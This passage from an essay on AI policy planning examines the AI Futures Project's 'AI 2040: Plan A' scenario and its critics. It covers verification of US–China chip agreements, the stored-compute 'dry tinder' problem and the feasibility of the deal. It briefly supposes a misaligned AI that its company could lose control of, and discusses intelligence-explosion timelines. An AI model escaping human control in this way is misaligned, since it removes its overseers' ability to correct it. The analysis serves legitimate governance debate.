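Other scenarios rest on optimistic assumptions, often that somebody will ignore their own interests. For example, countries that sign an AI safety agreement would otherwise be racing, so they will probably look for ways out of it. The AI Futures Project suggests challenging a scenario with "what if" questions, such as "What if a company's chief executive secretly wants to be a dictator?"

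A policy can also miss the important part of the problem. In *AI 2027*, an American company has an AI that speeds up its research 50-fold but may be misaligned, and a Chinese rival is two months behind. The company may lose control of the AI if it continues, but it loses its lead if it stops. A law that made AI companies liable for harm would hardly affect that choice. Someone who mainly fears misuse by criminals could answer with a different scenario, in which the courts keep working and damages matter. The AI Futures Project accepts that answer and agrees that liability could be a useful part of a larger package. The two sides would then have a specific disagreement about which future is more likely.

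One reader objected to the equilibrium test because governments don't reliably follow their interests. If Xi Jinping insulted Donald Trump on television, the two countries' incentives would barely change, but American policy might change a lot. The AI Futures Project allows irrational actors if the author gives a reason, but that still leaves the author much freedom to decide who will be irrational and when.

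### The missing verification technology

The AI Futures Project found the sixth weakness, inconsistency, in its own work. The team was drafting a scenario and wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause before either had a superhuman coder, an AI that programs better than the best people. They then realised that a robust agreement would be much harder without technology to verify it, and that much of this technology did not exist. So they added an "Operation Warp Speed for Verification" earlier in the story, named after the American crash programme for COVID-19 vaccines. This made the story more consistent and changed what the team wanted people to work on now.

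A list without dates could correctly have included both "agree on a pause" and "develop verification technology" without revealing the conflict between them. The conflict appears only when somebody compares the date of the pause with the time it takes to build the verification equipment. If superhuman coders will arrive at the start of 2029 and the equipment takes two years to build, work must begin by the start of 2027. If it begins a year late, the world will spend 2029 with either a pause that is hard to check or no pause at all. Planners can't choose when the coders arrive, so starting earlier may be the only fix.

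A list with arrows between its items would show that the pause depends on the equipment, but not whether there is enough time. A project manager's schedule, with a duration for each task, would show both without a story. Writing the story probably helped reveal the dependency in the first place, because an author who keeps asking how each government would try to cheat soon needs a way to catch it.

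Someone writing a list can notice the same thing. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues introduce the recommendations in IFP's report with a warning that their preferred way of slowing risky AI research will be impossible without preparation now. They also make verification technology one of their seven areas. But the warning is in the introduction, so a reader who goes straight to the numbered items could miss it.

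On 1 December 2026, *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, reported that verification tools were still not ready to deploy. A treaty to pause training today would probably require countries to shut data centres down and rely on inspectors and satellites. With the new tools, countries could turn the data centres back on. On this account, a pause is possible without the tools but costs far more, so it depends on them less than the order of events in the story might suggest.

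### *AI 2040: Plan A*

The finished scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, came out on 9 July 2026. According to Hamamoto's *What Is AI 2040?*, it covers 2027 to 2040 year by year in 90 pages. The AI Futures Project calls it a recommendation, not a prediction, although the authors do predict what would follow if governments took their advice.

| Period | Main events |
|---|---|
| Late 2020s | Companies race towards superintelligence, and AI dominates the 2028 presidential election |
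| 2029 | The United States and China agree to stop racing and to put their chips in data centres that both can audit |
| Early 2030s | Both raise a limit on AI ability at the same rate, and people everywhere can use the resulting systems |
| Mid-2030s | They pause at about the level of the best human experts and use those AIs for alignment research |
| 2040 | Aligned AIs take final control of nuclear weapons and similar dangers, and superintelligence follows |

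Without the deal, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030. The scenario delays it by about a decade, for several reasons that Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of it, explained in Astral Codex Ten. International agreements tend to collapse. The nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years, though the START treaties on nuclear arms lasted a few decades. The scenario also estimates that inspectors could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than ten years to become decisive. Chips and algorithms also keep improving, and eventually an academic laboratory might have enough equipment to build something dangerous. The signatories therefore must get what they want from the deal before any of these things happens.

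The story can stay readable because most of the detail is in 17 supplements. One explains how inspectors would trace the chips, for example, and another describes the monitoring equipment, which Alexander says would take one or two years to get ready. This resembles a multi-level list, except that the top level is a sequence of events.

The scenario also gives many actors something to do. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* sets out the duties that concern chips:

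- factories that make AI chips register with the government and accept inspections;
- buyers do the same, and need permission to resell;
- data centres must be very secure against hackers;
- data centres that train AI publish basic facts, such as the size of their training runs, and prove that they are running the code they claim to run;
- the chips eventually carry software that lets either country halt their work.

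AI companies must also publish their research. In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo added that hardware engineers could now build and test verification devices, and that policy staff could press for limits on how companies use their computing power, such as a split of 80 per cent for customers and 20 per cent for research.

These assignments are much more specific than "governments and developers", but most of the actors have accepted their tasks only in the story, so most of the tasks still have no owner. Alexander explained that America makes only good choices in the scenario, while other countries behave naturally and try to thwart it when that suits them. The authors therefore didn't apply their own equilibrium test to the American government, which has to propose the deal. That is reasonable in advice to that government, since advice is meant to change what its audience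 does, but it means the story is no evidence that the government will make those choices. The authors put the chance of something like Plan A happening at 5 to 20 per cent, and Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe even if it does. Together these figures give a 4 to 17 per cent chance that the world follows the plan and avoids catastrophe.

### What 90 pages leave open

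A day after publishing its scenario, the AI Futures Project released a list of its unfinished work. Several items are policies in the scenario that nobody could yet write into a regulation.

In the scenario, governments limit how persuasive AI systems may be. To enforce this, a regulator would need a standard that separates helping people learn something from convincing them that the AI is right, and the authors don't have one. They also want governments to cap the growth of computing power and robots, and let companies trade permits under the cap. This works for chips, because a regulator can count the calculations they perform per second, but there is no such unit for robots. A company could get around a limit on the number of robots by building fewer, stronger ones, and a limit on their weight by building lighter ones.

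Other gaps are choices the authors had not settled. If the United States and China agree not to build AI superweapons, either could gain an advantage by secretly building some. Without such an agreement, they might start an arms race that destroys the planet. The authors want someone to study which of these weapons are feasible and whether defences against them would work. They also had not decided how best to spend a defence budget of $100 trillion in the mid-2030s.

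The authors also asked for better numbers, including how often comparable international agreements have collapsed. Their whole schedule depends partly on that rate. By contrast, they say companies could resume building stronger models later than January 2030 without harm, as long as the countries can eventually agree on whether thieves could steal those models.

So a plan can be detailed in one part and thin in another. The authors admit that they know AI better than politics, and their coverage reflects their expertise, much as it does in MIRI's agenda. One critic argued in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* that the plan contains only half of a deal, because it has a lot of detail on making computing power visible to governments but no actual procedures for making decisions. Two governments could see everything in each other's data centres and still have no agreed way to decide when to raise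 the limit on AI ability. The AI Futures Project replied that the authors had debated how much structure to impose, and thought transparency and deterrence would be a significant improvement even if countries handled everything else case by case. They offered to adopt a better structure if someone proposed one, but their reply didn't supply the missing procedures.

### The costs of a single story

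The AI Futures Project conceded four costs when it proposed scenario scrutiny.

Readers can get stuck on specifics. A story can't easily state that the United States nationalises AI with 38 per cent probability, so readers can't tell a confident forecast from a guess, or an essential detail from decoration. *AI 2027* had this trouble with its title. Seven months after publication, its authors added a note explaining that they had considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, and that their median dates were somewhat later. The researcher Richard Ngo, who had helped to critique drafts of Plan A, recommended removing its dates so that people would not fixate on 2040. Zvi Mowshowitz disagreed in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), arguing that critics would then have complained about the lack of dates. Without dates, readers also couldn't have checked whether the verification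 equipment arrives in time.

Ngo and many other readers had a related complaint. Because the scenario mixes hopes with forecasts, it is hard to tell which events the authors want and which they included for realism. Thomas Larsen, one of the authors, pointed Ngo to a supplement that separates the two kinds, but someone who reads only the story still has to guess.

Stories are also long, so the AI Futures Project recommends giving busy policymakers a short list as well.

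The other two drawbacks affect the author's judgement. Writing out a plan can make the author more confident even though some parts stay as confused as before, and outside reviewers can catch only some of this. The author may also become attached to one future, because people tend to think an event is more likely when they can easily imagine it, and a scenario's author has spent months imagining one set of events. The group's remedy is to write several scenarios and prefer policies that work in many of them. Experiments on everyday tasks suggest another reason for care, because the steps people think about affect how long they expect a job to take.

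Marius Hobbhahn's first reaction to Plan A was that too many improbable things had to go right. He later decided that this reflected the difficulty of the problem, and called the plan a good one. Mowshowitz added that every real history contains unlikely events, so a scenario without any would be even less likely. That is a good defence of a forecast, but a plan needs a stronger one because some of its unlikely events may be requirements that must all be met. Ryan Greenblatt, who co-wrote the plan, gave a better answer. He said that the plan is fairly robust to partial or poor implementation, and that verification with strong transparency would help a lot even without the rest. If Greenblatt is right, much of the plan is closer to a list in which any item helps on its own than the single storyline suggests.

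### Stored computing power

The most useful criticism came from Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*. Under the deal, improvements in AI software pause from about 2030 while the world keeps building data centres. Total computing power grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The extra chips could help with safety research, but if the deal broke down, companies could use them to race to superintelligence much faster than they could have in 2030.

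Davidson's calculation uses the AI Futures Project's own estimate that ten times as much computing power makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, about five times as fast. If the deal failed in 2033, computing power would have increased tenfold twice, so the explosion would be 5 × 5 = 25 times as fast. By 2040 it would have increased tenfold four times, making the explosion 5⁴ = 625 times as fast. In its list of unfinished work, the group estimated that cutting computing power tenfold would make the explosion 6 times slower, with an 80 per cent range of 3.5 to 8. The table shows how long an explosion that would originally have lasted a year would take if the same factors apply to increases.

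| Speed-up per tenfold increase | Deal fails in 2033 | Deal fails in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 30 days | 2.4 days |
| 5 | 15 days | 14 hours |
| 6 | 10 days | 7 hours |
| 8 | 6 days | 2 hours |

The shortest times are hard to take literally, because the relationship might not hold over four tenfold steps. But even with the lowest factor, governments have only days to respond in 2040.

The plan anticipated this problem. One of its four principles is that progress should be reversible, and Kokotajlo explained that if the deal collapsed, the data centres built since it began would be destroyed. The plan calls this mutually assured compute destruction. If it worked, the world would return to roughly the amount of computing power it had before the deal. However, researchers would keep what they had learned in the meantime, and Davidson pointed out that unused software advances would accumulate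 as well. The measure would also require new political agreements. Kyle Corbitt, one of the readers Mowshowitz quoted, couldn't see Canadian voters letting China build thousands of data centres in their country so that the United States could easily strike them.

The AI Futures Project has since suggested that someone write a version of the plan that limits computing power instead of algorithms, which it thinks would also be easier to enforce. Davidson's objection shows an advantage of giving dates and quantities. A critic reading a list with the item "pause software progress and expand computing for safety research" could have guessed that the two parts conflict, but not calculated how badly.

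### Doubts about the politics

Many critics thought neither government would agree to the deal. Semafor's *View* compared the plan to a fairy tale in which leaders suddenly put aside politics and greed. Kokotajlo told Semafor that the aim was careful analysis, not persuasion, and that others might turn the analysis into something more compelling.

Alexander argues that China would agree because it is losing the race, so an enforced tie would be an improvement. Mowshowitz cited a critic named Yishan, who thought China might accept equality but not a deal that made American superiority permanent. If so, a deal acceptable to both sides might not exist. Mowshowitz replied that political limits can move quickly. Few people in January 2020 expected lockdowns and trillions of dollars in cash payments. The example shows that governments sometimes do things that had seemed impossible, but it doesn't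 help predict which ones.

A reader of the AI Futures Project's launch announcement applied the group's own test to American politics. In the scenario, presidential candidates propose ever more dramatic responses to AI. The reader asked why none of them would simply take over the AI companies, which are unpopular, when laws such as the Defense Production Act might allow it. This is an obvious move that the scenario leaves out. The group has asked for help from people who understand politics better, and for variants of the plan that would be easier to pass. Kokotajlo has already changed the order of events. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argues that Chinese progress depends largely on American progress, so slowing American progress would also slow China's.

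Others objected to the powers governments would gain. Ramez Naam thought the restrictions violated at least the spirit of the constitutional protections for speech and against unreasonable searches. Alexander replied that the chip rules resemble American rules for controlled medicines, which require factories and pharmacies to register and accept inspections. A month's supply of Xanax still costs about $14, and he guessed that the chip rules would raise chip prices by a few per cent. The comparison is fair for factories and data centres, but it doesn't cover the limits on persuasive AI, which are closer to restrictions on speech and have no agreed standard yet.

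Pethokoukis (2026), in *Superintelligence soon*, suggested that one absurd premise can discredit a whole scenario, and thought the economic argument in Plan A was weak. The scenario has growth of about 85 per cent a year by 2032–33, and only 8 per cent of Americans in paid work a few years later. Mowshowitz also found the economics optimistic but thought the recommendations would hold even if growth were much slower. That is mostly right, because inspectors can still check data centres when growth is slow. But Plan A also relies on rising payments to citizens to keep the deal popular, and slower growth would weaken that part. A false premise discredits only the steps that depend on it, and a scenario at least lets readers see which steps those are.

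### Scenarios and lists compared

A scenario shows the order of a plan's steps, and how they depend on each other, more clearly than a list does, but only along the path the author chose. The AI Futures Project describes its alternatives to Plan A, which include sabotaging rivals, racing ahead and halting AI indefinitely, in much less depth than Plan A itself. MIRI's agenda covers four futures, with much less narrative. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) presents five scenarios, including one in which AI progress levels off. That breadth helps a government prepare for several outcomes, but it is less useful for checking whether one plan allows enough time for every step. Checking this takes most of an author's effort even for a single path.

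A list can instead include only items that make sense across many possible futures. Fist and colleagues required each of their 23 recommendations to impose low costs, or bring clear benefits, even if automated AI research never becomes a serious risk. Plan A would not meet that requirement, because it would be an expensive mistake if superintelligence were decades away. Vitalik Buterin, who is unsure how AI will develop, suggested agreeing in advance on triggers for a slowdown, such as unemployment above 25 per cent. Such triggers would let an author keep a scenario's order of events without committing to its dates. Mowshowitz doubted that anyone would act on them, because people have ignored many earlier red lines.

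A scenario doesn't rank its parts either, so readers do it themselves. Mowshowitz predicted that most discussion would reduce Plan A to five points: slow down, make a deal with China, monitor computing power, threaten to destroy it, and expect rapid change anyway. Those five leave out total research transparency, one of the plan's four principles. Axios' *First look* (2026) put slowing down first, which Mowshowitz thought was accurate but easy to misread, because everything in the scenario still moves so fast.

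An author could get a rough ranking by deleting one event at a time and seeing how much of the story still works. Without the crash programme for verification, the 2029 deal becomes much harder to check, and nearly everything afterwards depends on that deal. Deleting the supplement on governing space changes almost nothing before 2040. The ranking would hold only for this path. In a future where countries shut their data centres down completely, inspectors and satellites might matter more than the equipment that lets the centres reopen.
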